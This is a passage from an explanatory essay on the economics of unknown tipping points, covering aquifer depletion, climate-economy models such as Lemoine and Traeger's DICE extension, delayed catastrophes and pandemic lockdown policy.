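Suppose someone with this prior is at level 1 and would receive 60 + x by stopping at x. The hazard is 0.1 and the damage is 61, so advancing one unit would bring an expected loss of about 6 for a gain of 1. If they looked only at the next step, they would stay. But if they planned to advance to 100, they would have a 63 percent chance of getting there safely and receiving 160. That plan is worth about 101 on average, compared with 61 for staying.

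The gain and the expected loss are equal at about 6.7, but this is the worst place to stop, because the person would have taken some of the most dangerous steps and turned down the safer ones that follow. Tsur and Zemel prove that the best plan never ends at a point like this, where the balance shifts from favouring stopping to favouring advancing. When the hazard can fall, people have to compare whole plans as well as single steps, and there may be several separate resting intervals.

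This makes the choice of prior even more important. Someone sure that the threshold lies before 100 should become more reluctant as they approach 100. For someone who thinks the threshold could be at any scale, the first steps may be the hardest to justify.

### Why having more to lose means stopping earlier

In the toy example with a uniform prior, each extra unit of wealth B moves the best stopping point half a unit closer to the start. The extra wealth increases what a crossing would destroy, without making the threshold any more likely to lie just ahead.

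The same difference separates two of Tsur and Zemel's cases. In the first, seawater would permanently ruin an aquifer. If the water is worth pumping at all, it is always worth drawing the aquifer down at least a little, because an untouched aquifer provides no income to lose. In the second, drawing down a river could drive a species extinct, and society would incur a penalty even if it had barely begun to use the water. A larger penalty widens the resting interval by moving its lower edge closer to the untouched river. If the penalty is high enough, people should never draw the river down any further, wherever they start.

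If people know the level at which the species would die out, they let it die and use the water when the penalty is small enough. When the penalty is larger, they stop just before that level, and increasing the penalty further changes nothing because they never incur it. If they don't know the level, they may incur the penalty by accident, so even a slight increase in the penalty gives them a reason to stop slightly earlier.

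Tsur and Zemel describe their earlier model of a growing economy in which greenhouse gases make a catastrophe more likely. In this model, the best plan in the long run is to stop all human emissions. As the economy grows, it has more to lose and can more easily afford to replace fossil fuels.

### Greenhouse gases

Tsur and Zemel's 1996 paper on global warming finds the same kind of resting interval for the concentration of greenhouse gases.

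When the concentration is below the interval, the world should emit more than nature removes until the concentration reaches the lower edge. Inside the interval, emissions should equal natural removal. Above it, emissions should be lower than natural removal until the concentration falls to the upper edge. If people ignored the possible catastrophe, they would aim for a single concentration from any starting point.

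Tsur and Zemel show that one can find the edges of the interval by comparing staying at each concentration with moving slightly away from it, without first working out the best path of emissions over time. This makes the calculation easier, but it still requires an estimate of the hazard, which people can't get from survival alone.

The three cases also affect what past emissions imply for policy. If the world has already passed the lower edge without a catastrophe, the model gives it a reason to stop raising the concentration but not to return to the lower edge. That advice depends on knowing that past emissions have not already triggered a catastrophe.

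### Why some catastrophes are a reason to hurry

Clarke and Reed found that the risk of a permanent collapse can make it best to exploit a resource faster, which seems to contradict the advice above. Tsur and Zemel (1998), in *Pollution control in an uncertain environment*, show that the effect of a catastrophe risk depends largely on whether people can repair the damage. If they can, the risk leads them to pollute less under quite general conditions, but the risk of an irreversible catastrophe can lead them to pollute more.

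*Endangered aquifers* explains why, using an aquifer that faces some chance of ruin every year. In the first case, this chance is the same at any depth.

If seawater would ruin the aquifer for good, the danger works like a higher discount rate, as described earlier. The farmers therefore pump more now and end up with a lower water table than they would without the danger.

If they could instead flush out the salt for a fixed price, they would keep the water they had saved. Pumping less would not reduce the chance of having to pay, and pumping more would not help either. However high the price, they should settle at the same depth as they would if there were no danger.

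If the yearly chance of seawater entering an aquifer rises as the water table falls, and the price of repair is fixed, the aquifer's users should pump less. A higher water table makes them less likely to have to pay for the repair.

When the threshold is unknown, the farmers have no reason to hurry, even if crossing it would do permanent damage, because the water they leave in the ground is safe as long as they hold the water table steady.

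### What the resting interval depends on

The advice to stay at 60 assumes that crossing the threshold would have shown at once. Liski and Salanié argue that this assumption doesn't fit most real situations. They cite research suggesting that delays in the climate system will keep people from learning the true nature of the problem for decades. A delay also changes the stopping rule, because later harm counts for less today.

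The model also assumes that the farmers get no warning and learn only that they have not yet crossed the threshold. Tsur and Zemel note that if seawater came in gradually, farmers who monitored it could adjust their pumping and avoid the damage. Suppose they planned to stop at 40 metres but their wells began to taste slightly salty at 35. They might now want to raise the water table again, which the best plan in the original model never does. The proof of that result relies on a safe descent only ever making the depths already visited look safer, which is no longer true when a descent can also produce warnings.

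Finally, the farmers need a safe place to stop. In a hazard-rate model no place is safe, and *Endangered aquifers* finds that the resting interval then disappears. Even where a fixed threshold makes standing still safe, people must be able to do it. If the activity has momentum, those who decide to stop at 40 may not actually stop until 50.

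## How much does a possible threshold change the best policy?

The climate has this kind of momentum, so if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air stopped rising tomorrow, the planet would keep warming for years. Economists have built models that include both this momentum and an unknown threshold, to calculate how a possible threshold should change policy today.

Lemoine and Traeger began with DICE, a model of the world economy and climate by the economist William Nordhaus, which US government agencies have used to put a price on carbon emissions. In DICE, economic activity releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet and so reduces output. A planner decides how much output to consume, how much to invest and how much to spend on cutting emissions. The damage from warming changes smoothly with temperature and disappears if the temperature falls back.

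They then added a temperature threshold to the model. Crossing it changes the climate permanently. The level, x, is the rise in global temperature since 1900, which was 0.73°C in 2005, the model's first year. They studied two kinds of change separately.

- **Stronger feedbacks.** Warming might, for example, release methane from frozen ground, which causes more warming. In DICE, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C. After the threshold, it does so by 4, 5 or 6°C.
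- **Weaker carbon sinks.** Oceans, soils and forests take carbon dioxide out of the air. After the threshold, they take up 25, 50 or 75 percent less.

### Two equations and the risk that links them

The planner has to choose for every year to come, which is too much to solve at once. A Bellman equation simplifies the problem by splitting it into this year's choice and the value of everything that follows. Let S describe the state of the world: its capital, carbon dioxide, temperature and date. Once the world has crossed the threshold, the value of the best plan is

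V₁(S) = max { u + β × E[V₁(S′)] }

Here u is the satisfaction people get from this year's consumption, and S′ is the state of the world next year, which depends on what the planner does now. The discount factor β makes later years count for less, and E averages over random swings in temperature. "Max" means the planner chooses the level of consumption and the emission cuts that make the total as large as possible.

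Before the threshold, the planner doesn't know which climate next year will bring. If p is the chance of crossing during the coming year, the value of the best plan is

V₀(S) = max { u + β × E[(1 − p) × V₀(S′) + p × V₁(S′)] }

The old climate continues with probability 1 − p, and the world moves permanently to the second problem with probability p. Lemoine and Traeger therefore solve for V₁ first and use it to find V₀.

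The difference V₀ − V₁ replaces the damage, D. Tsur and Zemel fixed the loss from a climate catastrophe in advance, but here the loss depends on how people respond. If feedbacks strengthen while there is still little carbon dioxide in the air, people can avoid much of the extra warming by cutting emissions sharply. The loss is larger if there is already a lot of carbon dioxide, because people can't remove it quickly.

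For p, Lemoine and Traeger assume that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the warmest temperature so far, m, and 4.27°C. If next year's temperature is x′, then

p = (x′ − m) / (4.27 − m)

If next year is no warmer than m, p is zero. Warming by 0.1°C from 0.73°C carries a risk of 0.1/3.54, or about 2.8 percent. The same warming from 3.27°C carries a risk of 0.1/1, or 10 percent, because under a uniform prior each safe step raises the risk of the next. Warming by 0.1°C usually takes several years, so the risk in any single year is smaller.

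### What one more tonne costs

The best carbon tax equals the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, known as the social cost of carbon. A possible threshold adds two terms to this harm. Lemoine and Traeger call them the marginal hazard effect and the differential welfare impact:

marginal hazard effect = (increase in p from one more tonne) × (V₀ − V₁)

differential welfare impact = p × (extra harm the tonne does if the world has crossed)

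A possible climate threshold can raise the cost of emitting a tonne of greenhouse gas in two ways. Each tonne makes a crossing more likely, and a tonne already in the air may do more harm after a crossing than before it.

Suppose a crossing would cost the world $20 trillion, and one more tonne raises the chance of crossing this year by one part in ten trillion. The marginal hazard effect is then $2. Suppose also that the chance of crossing this year is 1 percent, and that the tonne would do $10 of harm without a crossing and $20 after one. The differential welfare impact is 1 percent of the extra $10, or 10 cents.

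In Lemoine and Traeger's results, too, the marginal hazard effect is much larger than the differential welfare impact, which is too small to see on their graph. But both terms cover only the coming year, and most of the increase in the tax comes from later years, because a tonne emitted today also changes the chance of crossing the threshold long afterwards.

The differential welfare impact can even be negative. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of eurozone governments that borrow heavily. More debt makes a crisis more likely, but if a government expects creditors to write off part of its debt in a crisis, each extra euro it borrows costs it less.

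Eco-Business' *Climate catastrophe*, by another group of modellers, found a similar split in a model whose hazard rate rises with the carbon in the atmosphere. Its social cost of carbon dioxide is $71 per tonne, of which about $52 reflects the greater chance of catastrophe, $14 the effect on life after a catastrophe, and $6 ordinary damage.

### The size of the effect

The table below compares the best policy in DICE without a tipping point to the best policies with the strongest version of each tipping point. The temperatures are for a world that happens never to reach the threshold. The last column gives the chance, under the prior, that the threshold lies between 0.73°C and the peak temperature.

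| Possible tipping point | Best tax in 2015, per tonne of CO₂ | Peak warming | Chance of crossing by the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner assumes there is none | about $10 | 3.3°C | 73% |
| Carbon sinks weaken by 75% | $14 | 3.0°C | 64% |
| Feedbacks double the warming | $13.50 | 2.8°C | 58% |

The tax is only a few dollars higher in 2015, but the gap widens later in the century. Most of the extra emissions cuts that lower the peak temperature by half a degree take place then.

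Even a planner who fully accounts for the strongest feedbacks accepts a 58 percent chance of triggering them. In this model, crossing the threshold makes later generations poorer but doesn't ruin them, and the planner discounts their losses. The result would not apply to a catastrophe that destroyed everything.

These figures come from the 2012 working paper, which reports that tipping points raise the near-term tax by up to 45 percent. The abstract of the published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), still reports the half-degree cut in peak warming, but it replaces the 45 percent figure with the finding that tipping points raise the tax more strongly over time.

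The dollar figures also depend on how often the planner can change policy, which is another reason not to rely on them. In DICE the planner sets policy once a decade, but in Lemoine and Traeger's model the planner can adjust it every year. This change alone lowered the best tax for 2015 by about $4 a tonne, as much as the strongest tipping point raised it.

They also varied the upper limit of the prior between 3 and 9°C. With a limit of 3°C, the first tenth of a degree carries a 4.4 percent risk, the best tax in 2015 rises to as much as $16.50, and warming peaks just above 2.5°C. As the limit rises, the best policy moves back toward the one with no tipping point. With a limit of 9°C, the threshold has a 69 percent chance of lying above 3.33°C, where warming peaks under the best policy with no tipping point, compared with 27 percent in the main version.

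A wider prior therefore makes the planner less cautious. Raising the upper limit makes the planner less certain where the threshold is, but it also makes the planner more optimistic, because the average threshold moves further away, from 2.5°C to about 4.9°C.

### Disliking unknown odds

Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that might be weighted either way. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it seems relevant here because nobody knows the odds of crossing a climate threshold nearly as well as the odds of a warm year.

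Lemoine and Traeger gave their planner an extra dislike of the threshold risk, which could raise or lower spending on prevention. Someone who dreads the bad outcome will pay more to make it less likely, but will also want to keep money in case it happens anyway. When the yearly risk is small, as it is here, the first motive is usually stronger.

Even an extreme dislike of ambiguity had little effect. For tipping points of moderate strength, it raised the tax by 6 percent in 2015. By 2050 the increase was 12 percent for feedbacks and 7 percent for carbon sinks. Peak temperature changed by less than 0.2°C. The later article *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) also reports only a small increase in the tax.

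Ambiguity can also be a reason to cut emissions less. In the model in *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (KeAi, 2025), planners who dislike ambiguity about the climate or the damage it causes cut emissions more, but those who dislike ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions cut them less.

### Why the plateau disappears

In Tsur and Zemel's aquifer model, the best plan eventually holds the water table steady. Lemoine and Traeger found something similar for the climate, but only after they removed the climate's momentum from their model.

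Suppose the world is at its warmest so far, and one more tonne of carbon dioxide does $20 of ordinary damage. If that tonne raises the temperature to a new high, the risk of crossing the threshold adds $10. The next tonne therefore costs $30, although the last one cost only $20. If avoiding a tonne costs $25, people should avoid any emissions that would raise the temperature, but not cut further. They should hold the temperature steady until technology brings the cost of avoiding a tonne below $20, and then let the planet cool.

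To test this, Lemoine and Traeger built a version of their model in which temperature responds immediately to carbon dioxide. The best policy then kept the temperature constant for most of a century. When they restored the delay, the temperature instead rose to a peak and then fell.

One reason is that the planner can't just hold the temperature where it is. Suppose the temperature has reached 2.5°C, but the carbon dioxide already in the air will eventually bring it to 3°C. If people hold carbon dioxide constant, they still run a 28 percent risk of crossing the threshold on the way to 3°C. Warming stops only after carbon dioxide starts to fall. On the best path without tipping points, carbon dioxide peaks in 2163 and temperature in 2187. To hold the temperature at its peak, people would then have to raise emissions again, just when cutting them has become cheaper.

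The delay also weakens the reason to stay exactly at the edge. A tonne emitted today hardly changes next year's temperature, so it hardly changes next year's risk. In the example above, the $10 jump in cost at the edge shrinks to almost nothing. The risk remains, but most of it comes in later years.

A planner who wants to stop at a given temperature must act well before reaching it, because past emissions continue to warm the world. Even if all the temperatures reached so far are safe, those emissions are already warming it beyond them.

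When people know the limit, the delay between emissions and warming can help them. In *Steering the Climate System*, Lemoine and Rudik (2017) looked for the cheapest way to keep warming below a chosen level. The cheapest path uses the delay to postpone cuts and allow more emissions in total. This is a poor guide when the limit is unknown, because people who postpone cuts may discover the threshold only after they have committed to further warming.

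It is less clear how far the plateau result applies to the real climate. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (Cai, 2020) describes a simpler account that some climate scientists now prefer, in which warming at any time is almost proportional to all the carbon emitted so far. If that is right, warming roughly stops when net emissions stop. The plateau would then be possible after all, because people could stay at the edge of the safe region by keeping net emissions at zero.

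### More tipping points and other models

The climate may have several thresholds, and crossing one could bring the next closer. *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), a conference draft, includes three at once. The first two strengthen feedbacks and weaken carbon sinks, as before. The third makes economic damage grow with the cube of the temperature rise instead of its square, as it might if an ice sheet collapsed and the sea rose quickly.

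Each threshold has its own uniform prior, this time up to 7.8°C. With three thresholds, the planner in 2005 again expects the first to be at 2.5°C.

Together, the three thresholds raised the best tax for 2015 from $5.70 to $11 a tonne, and lowered peak warming from almost 4°C to just under 3°C. On its own, the change in damage added $2.40 to the tax, the stronger feedbacks $1.50 and the weaker sinks $1.10. The combined increase was 5 percent larger than the sum of these in 2015 and 30 percent larger in 2050, because crossing one threshold can make the others more likely or more harmful. This outweighed the overlap between the three increases, which arises because a tax that helps avoid one threshold also helps avoid the others.

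The tax of $11 with three tipping points is close to the $10 that the 2012 model gave with none. One reason is that DICE contained an allowance for catastrophes, which made up about half of its damage at 1°C of warming. Lemoine and Traeger removed this allowance to avoid counting the same danger twice. Comparing taxes within one model is therefore more informative than comparing them across models.

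The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), confirms that the tax nearly doubles and that peak warming falls by about 1°C. It also finds that the three tipping points raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 percent.

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, object that models like Lemoine and Traeger's treat the full impact of a tipping point as immediate and known in advance. The objection is only partly fair to the 2012 model. The planner in that model knows exactly how the climate's behaviour will change, and the change happens at once, but the extra warming and damage take time to build up.

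In Cai and colleagues' own model, economic growth varies unpredictably, and a tipping event takes an uncertain time to unfold and does an uncertain amount of harm. Converted from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide (dividing by 3.67), their social cost for 2005 is about $10 per tonne with no uncertainty, $17 with uncertain growth alone, and $34 with both uncertain growth and a possible tipping event. Other plausible assumptions about tipping raise it to $97. These increases don't require an extreme disaster, and uncertainty about how much harm a tipping event would do raises the social cost by itself.

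The published article (Cai and Lontzek 2019) has the same title and keeps the main conclusion that both kinds of risk substantially affect the social cost of carbon.

But they use a hazard-rate model, in which the planner never learns that a temperature is safe by reaching it. This gives the planner more reason to cool the planet, and may explain part of the difference from Lemoine and Traeger's results.

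A hazard rate doesn't always lead to a stricter policy. *The Dangers of Abatement Procrastination in a Tipping Climate* (Titton, 2024) compares a model with random tipping to one in which the threshold comes from the physics of ice. As ice melts, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, and beyond a certain point the warming feeds itself. The best policy cut emissions much faster with the physical threshold than with random tipping, where it was almost the same as in a climate that warms quickly but never tips. But the planner in the physical model knows how the ice behaves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an unknown threshold.

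All these estimates may be too low. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, a 2021 synthesis of earlier models, found that tipping points increase economic losses almost everywhere. It notes that most of its numbers are probably underestimates, because economists have not yet modelled some tipping points or some possible interactions between them.

### How much depends on a guess

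The most serious objection to these results is that the prior is a guess and largely determines the answer. Lemoine and Traeger use a uniform prior because climate science gives them no reason to think a threshold is more likely at one temperature than at another close to it. They set the average threshold at 2.5°C partly because this fits the political goal of limiting warming to 2°C. This is somewhat circular, because a policy target helps set the prior they use to find the best policy.

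The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives students a similar model to solve. According to its solutions, the factor by which the social cost of carbon rises is "an output of the hazard calibration" and should not be treated as a universal multiplier.

Cai reports broader criticism of such climate-economy models. The economist Robert Pindyck considers them fundamentally misleading, while Geoffrey Heal thinks they help people understand how complex systems behave but are too inaccurate to rely on for numbers. Cai answers that governments often have to choose a number anyway, such as the size of a carbon tax.

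Lemoine and Traeger accept that any probabilities for the threshold are "guesstimates". They therefore try different upper limits, add ambiguity aversion, and ask climate scientists to narrow the range of plausible thresholds.

These tests vary the prior's upper limit but keep the prior uniform, so they never try a prior, such as a power law, under which the risk falls as the world warms. Ambiguity aversion changes how much the planner dislikes the risk but not the probabilities, so its small effect doesn't show that the choice of prior matters little.

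In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) instead look for policies that hold up under a broad range of uncertainty, and ask when greater concern about uncertainty should lead to earlier action.

A possible threshold is a reason to tax emissions more, but how much more is less certain. As long as the threshold might lie just ahead and crossing it would do harm, emitting one more tonne makes that harm more likely, whatever the shape of the prior. Whether the tax should rise by 5 percent or 100 percent depends on how likely the threshold is to lie within reach and how much harm crossing it would do.

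Finding the threshold sooner may help only a little. Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, estimates that not knowing where a tipping point lies raises the social cost of carbon by 12 to 50 percent, and that discovering it early reduces this increase by only 9 percent.

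## What if the harm arrives long after the threshold is crossed?

The farmers who stopped at ten metres could relax because seawater would have ruined their wells at once if they had dug too deep. Suppose instead that seawater takes a year on average to seep through the rock to the wells. Clean wells no longer prove that the farmers are safe, because seawater may already be seeping towards them.

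Most earlier models rule out a long delay between crossing the threshold and the harm. Tsur and Zemel's farmers would notice a crossing at once, and so would Lemoine and Traeger's planner, because the delay in their climate model comes before the crossing. In their review of this literature, *The Economics of Tipping Points*, Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) describe both models as treating a level reached without a catastrophe as perfectly safe. Newer work often keeps this assumption. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) adds random shocks to the resource, but the manager learns about the threshold only when the reserve falls to a new low.

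Liski and Salanié drop the assumption of instant learning in a model that the *Review of Economic Studies* has accepted for publication.

### How to calculate the legacy

One paper compares the problem to skating on thin ice. The ice cracks when the skater goes too far out, but holds for a while before it breaks. The harm depends on how far the skater is from shore when it breaks, so turning back before then may help. In the paper's model, the skater can't hear the crack and learns of it only when the ice gives way.

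The threshold and the prior F are the same as before, but there is now a random delay between triggering a catastrophe and its occurrence. Once people have triggered a catastrophe, it occurs at a constant rate α, so the average delay is 1/α. Nothing they do after that can prevent it or change its timing.

People who have had no catastrophe could be in either of two positions. The threshold may still be ahead of them, which has a prior probability of 1 − F(m). Or they may have crossed it some time ago and the harm has not arrived yet. If they crossed it a years ago, the chance that the harm is still pending is e^(−αa). The survival probability q adds up both possibilities:

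q = [1 − F(m)] + pending

Here "pending" takes each location already passed, multiplies its prior probability by e^(−αa), and adds up the results. With T(X) as the time when people first passed location X, and t as the present,

pending = ∫ f(X) × e^(−α(t − T(X))) dX, over all X below m

The legacy, π, is the share of the survival probability that comes from this second part:

π = pending / q

Each new advance adds to the legacy. If people stop advancing, the pending part shrinks and the legacy falls toward zero. If there is no delay, nothing is ever pending, and the farmers have the same safe region as before.

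### Why the speed of approach matters

Suppose two villages have identical aquifers and lower their water tables to the same depth in ten steps. Each step covers 2 percent of the prior probability for where the threshold lies, so at the outset the ten steps together had a 20 percent chance of crossing it. Once the threshold is crossed, seawater takes 12 months on average to reach the wells. The first village takes a step every two months, and the second takes one every two years. Both have just taken the last step and still have clean wells.

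To compare them, imagine a thousand villages of each kind. In both groups, 200 cross the threshold on the way down.

- Among the fast villages, the salt has already reached 94 and is on its way to another 106. Of the 906 that still have clean wells, 106 are doomed, so the legacy is about 12 percent.
- Among the slow villages, the salt has reached 177 and is on its way to only 23. Of the 823 with clean wells, 23 are doomed, and the legacy is about 3 percent.

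The two villages have reached the same depth and neither has seen harm, but the faster one should be about four times as worried that it has already gone too far. Guillouet and Martimort make the same point with two histories that lead to the same level. Survival is good evidence that the threshold is still ahead if most of the advance happened long ago, but almost no evidence if it happened recently.

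Going slowly gave the sea more time to arrive, so villages that still have clean wells have better reason to trust them, but it did not make a crossing less likely. The fast village can get most of the same reassurance by waiting. If it pauses for about 18 months at the bottom, its legacy also falls to 3 percent, three years after it began, compared with 18 years for the slow village. But slow villages are more likely to discover a mistake before going much deeper, which matters if the harm is worse at greater depths.

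How much a clean record proves also depends on the length of the delay:

| Average delay | Legacy with a step every two months | Legacy with a step every two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 12% | 3% |
| 10 years | 19% | 11% |

If the average delay is ten years, clean wells tell the fast village almost nothing, and its chance of having crossed the threshold is still close to the 20 percent it started with. If the farmers don't know the delay, clean wells are slight evidence that it is long, because a fast village has a 99 percent chance of clean wells at the end of its descent if the average delay is ten years and a 91 percent chance if it is one year.

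These figures assume that the salt is equally likely to arrive in any month once it is on its way. If it always took exactly a year, the legacies would be about 13 and 2 percent, and a year's pause would show for certain whether any salt was on its way.

### Two targets

A delay also makes the harm count for less today. On average, a loss that occurs at rate α after triggering has to be multiplied by

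delay factor = α / (α + ρ)

With an average delay of 20 years and a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the delay factor is one half. This alone makes people bolder, and in the earlier example, where the resting interval ran from 40 to 80, it raises the lower edge from 40 to about 51.

The legacy's effect is harder to see. Liski and Salanié study it by imagining two planners who each know something a real planner doesn't.

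The first knows that no past advance has triggered a catastrophe, and only has to worry about the next step. This planner should stop advancing at a level called QE (E for experimentation), where

marginal gain = delay factor × h × D

This is the earlier stopping rule with the delay factor added.

The second knows that a catastrophe is already on its way. Crossing the threshold is no longer a concern, but the level at the moment the harm arrives may affect how bad it is. Let D′ be the extra damage from being one unit higher at that moment. This planner should aim for the level QD (D for damages), where

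marginal gain = delay factor × D′

A real planner is somewhere between the two. If it is best to advance for a while and then stop for good, Liski and Salanié show that the stopping point satisfies

marginal gain = delay factor × [ (1 − π) × h × D + π × D′ ]

The legacy determines how much weight each concern gets. The rule becomes the one for QE when π is zero and the one for QD when π is one. Liski and Salanié note that these two extremes match the unknown-threshold and hazard-rate models described earlier.

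Whether a larger legacy calls for going further or for pulling back depends on which target is higher. For an invented example, suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, that the delay factor is one half, and that the marginal gain is 1 − x/80, so that people would go to 80 if there were no danger. Now compare two catastrophes:

- One does damage of 30 + 0.15x. Most of the loss is fixed, so being at a lower level when it arrives helps little.
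- The other does damage of 0.015x². Being at half the level cuts the loss by three quarters.

At level 50, the loss would be 37.5 in both cases. QE is 50 in both, so two planners who know that they have triggered nothing should stop at the same place. But QD is 74 in the first case and 36 in the second, so two planners who know that a catastrophe is coming should move in opposite directions.

### When it pays to go further

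Liski and Salanié's first theorem applies when QE is lower than QD, as in the first catastrophe, and people have not yet reached QE. The best plan then never retreats and ends somewhere between QE and QD. It ends higher when the legacy at the stopping point is higher.

In the example, someone with no legacy stops at 50. With a legacy of 12 percent they stop at about 52, and with 50 percent at about 58. They go further out of fatalism, because if disaster is probably coming and holding back would do little to lessen it, they may as well enjoy the benefits of advancing while they last. But a modest legacy justifies only a small extra advance, since the decision still depends mostly on the danger of causing a catastrophe that they could avoid.

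Once they stop, they stay at that level. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy fades, and the fatalistic argument for going further weakens with it. They also have no reason to retreat, because a lower level would bring smaller benefits.

Liski and Salanié apply this to a pandemic, with the number of infected people as the level and a collapse of the health system as the catastrophe. The planner weighs economic output against deaths. In one simulation, the planner gives output a lot of weight, and infections start at 32 units. The planner would aim for 300 units if no collapse were possible, 50 if certain that none had been triggered, and 110 if certain that one was coming. The faster infections rise before the plan begins, the higher the legacy and the more infections the planner tolerates in the end. Infections keep rising so quickly along these paths that the legacy rises too.

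The result is more extreme in a simple carbon budget model, where every tonne emitted brings the same benefit and people would never stop emitting if the climate posed no danger. If that benefit exceeds the extra damage a tonne would do in a catastrophe, discounted for the delay, there is a critical legacy below which people should eventually stop emitting and above which they should emit as much as possible for ever, making the catastrophe certain. This depends on the benefit of another tonne never shrinking, however much people have already emitted, so it is better read as a warning about that assumption than as advice on climate policy.

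### When it pays to pull back and wait

In the second theorem, QD is lower than QE, as with the second catastrophe. A high legacy is now a reason for caution, because a lower level would limit the damage if the harm arrived.

Suppose someone has reached 55 so fast that the legacy is 50 percent, and that they can change their level quickly and easily. They should go back to about 44. If nothing happens, they gradually become more confident that they never crossed the threshold, and they can let the level rise again. After about 24 years the legacy has fallen to 23 percent, and they should be back at 55. They should not go beyond it, since 55 is already higher than QE.

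In the earlier models, there was no reason for such a round trip, because people who had reached 55 safely knew as much on the first day as they would 24 years later. When the harm is delayed, people learn by waiting, even if they try nothing new.

People who have not yet reached QE may also pull back, wait and then resume, but in the long run they go on to QE. The legacy affects only the path to QE, because it disappears if people wait long enough. The theorem assumes that the best plan stops short of both the no-danger level and the furthest possible threshold. Liski and Salanié expect this to hold when damage rises steeply enough with the level.

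In Liski and Salanié's second pandemic simulation, the planner cares more about deaths, and infections start at 230 units. The best policy is a complete lockdown followed by a gradual relaxation. The lockdown is longer when the starting legacy is higher (they try 10, 50 and 90 percent), but in all three cases infections return to 230 if the health system doesn't collapse.

They suggest that beliefs about the legacy could also explain why similar Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could contain the virus and that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. Sweden kept its rules fairly lenient, while Finland and Norway imposed strict ones early. By late 2022, exposure to the virus had converged across these countries, and excess deaths over the three pandemic years were similar.

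Tegnell's argument resembles the fatalism of the first theorem, but we can't infer what a government believed from its policy alone. A strict lockdown is consistent with a low legacy if retreat does little to limit the damage, and with a high legacy if retreat helps a lot. The governments may also have weighed lives against output differently, or judged the virus differently.

### When crossing only makes a catastrophe possible

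Guillouet and Martimort independently developed a similar model, in which an unseen crossing makes a catastrophe possible, at a constant rate from then on. This is equivalent to Liski and Salanié's random delay, so someone trying to work out whether they have already crossed would do the same calculation.

The two models differ in what people can do. Guillouet and Martimort's decision-maker earns income only by advancing, as a mining company earns money by digging. Stopping earns nothing and the level can't fall, so the choice is how fast to advance. A decision-maker who ignored the future would always advance at the speed that earns the most now. Three effects make the best speed different from this one.

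The *irreversibility effect* is a reason to go slowly while the threshold may still be ahead, because nobody can undo a crossing. It applies even if everyone knows where the threshold is. Guillouet and Martimort give an example in which the most profitable speed is 2, the discount rate is 1 percent, and catastrophe arrives one year on average after the threshold is crossed. If the threshold is known to be at 10, the decision-maker starts at a speed of 0.59 and slows to 0.20 just before reaching it. Getting there takes about 25 years, instead of five at a speed of 2. After the crossing, nothing can lower the risk, so the speed jumps to 2.

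The *pseudo-learning effect* is the extra caution, mentioned earlier, that survival can justify. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the threshold had already been crossed at the start, and a 10 percent chance that it is at 10. There is probably little left to protect, so the best initial speed is 1.85. After five years without a catastrophe, the chance that the threshold had already been crossed falls to about 6 percent. The decision-maker now probably has something to protect, and has already come a good part of the way toward a threshold at 10. From about then on, the best speed is lower than it would be at the same date for someone who had always known that the threshold was at 10.

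This agrees with Liski and Salanié's first theorem, in which a lower legacy is a reason to stop earlier. In their second theorem, survival has the opposite effect, because people who had pulled back to limit the damage can let the level rise again.

The *end-of-support effect* makes people less cautious. The support of a prior is the range of threshold locations to which it assigns nonzero probability. If that range ends at 100, someone at 99 who could not have seen a crossing will be almost sure that they have already crossed. They will think there is hardly anything left to protect, so they will speed up. If a crossing were immediately visible, someone who had reached 99 safely would know that the threshold was between 99 and 100, and would go very slowly.

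This last effect is negligible in the example with two possible locations, where it changes the speed just before 10 by about one part in 200,000. But when the prior is spread continuously up to a fixed limit, it brings the speed back to the most profitable one. Even with an exponential prior, which has no upper limit, the speed approaches the most profitable one over time, because the decision-maker keeps advancing and becomes more certain of having already crossed the threshold. This final loss of caution depends on the assumption that stopping is worth nothing. People who can live well at a fixed level, as the farmers can, may stop long before they are almost sure that they have gone too far.

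### Stress and unclear signals

In both of these models, someone who has crossed the threshold can't undo it. Crépin and Nævdal (2020), in *Inertia Risk*, describe a kind of delay that leaves time to act. High temperatures put an ecosystem under stress, which builds up over time, and the catastrophe happens when the stress passes an unknown threshold. If the level is x and the stress is s, then

ds/dt = a × x − c × s

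The first term is the stress that the level adds and the second is the stress that the system absorbs.

Suppose a is 1 and c is 0.1 a year. People stop raising the level at 10, when the stress is 40, and feel safe because nothing has happened. But if they hold the level there, the stress keeps rising toward 100. If the stress threshold is at 70, they will cross it about seven years later, without having raised the level again. They could prevent this by lowering the level below 7 before then. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019), a summary of the research, mentions more time to react as an advantage of planning with such a model.

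In Crépin and Nævdal's model, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas in standard models it is typically either 0 or 1. The stress lags behind the level, so it can still cross its threshold after people stop raising the level. Liski and Salanié point out that people in this model learn immediately when the stress crosses its threshold, so they never have to wonder whether it already has.

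The signs that a threshold has been crossed may also be unclear. Tankov and De Angelis, in *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, model a carbon budget of unknown size, where measurement errors make it hard to tell whether the climate has tipped. People in their model are reluctant to cut emissions before tipping but want to avoid the physical risks that follow it. The best policy alternates between periods of strong and weak action as the perceived chance of having crossed the threshold changes. A government that tightened its climate policy and later relaxed it could therefore be responding sensibly to new measurements.

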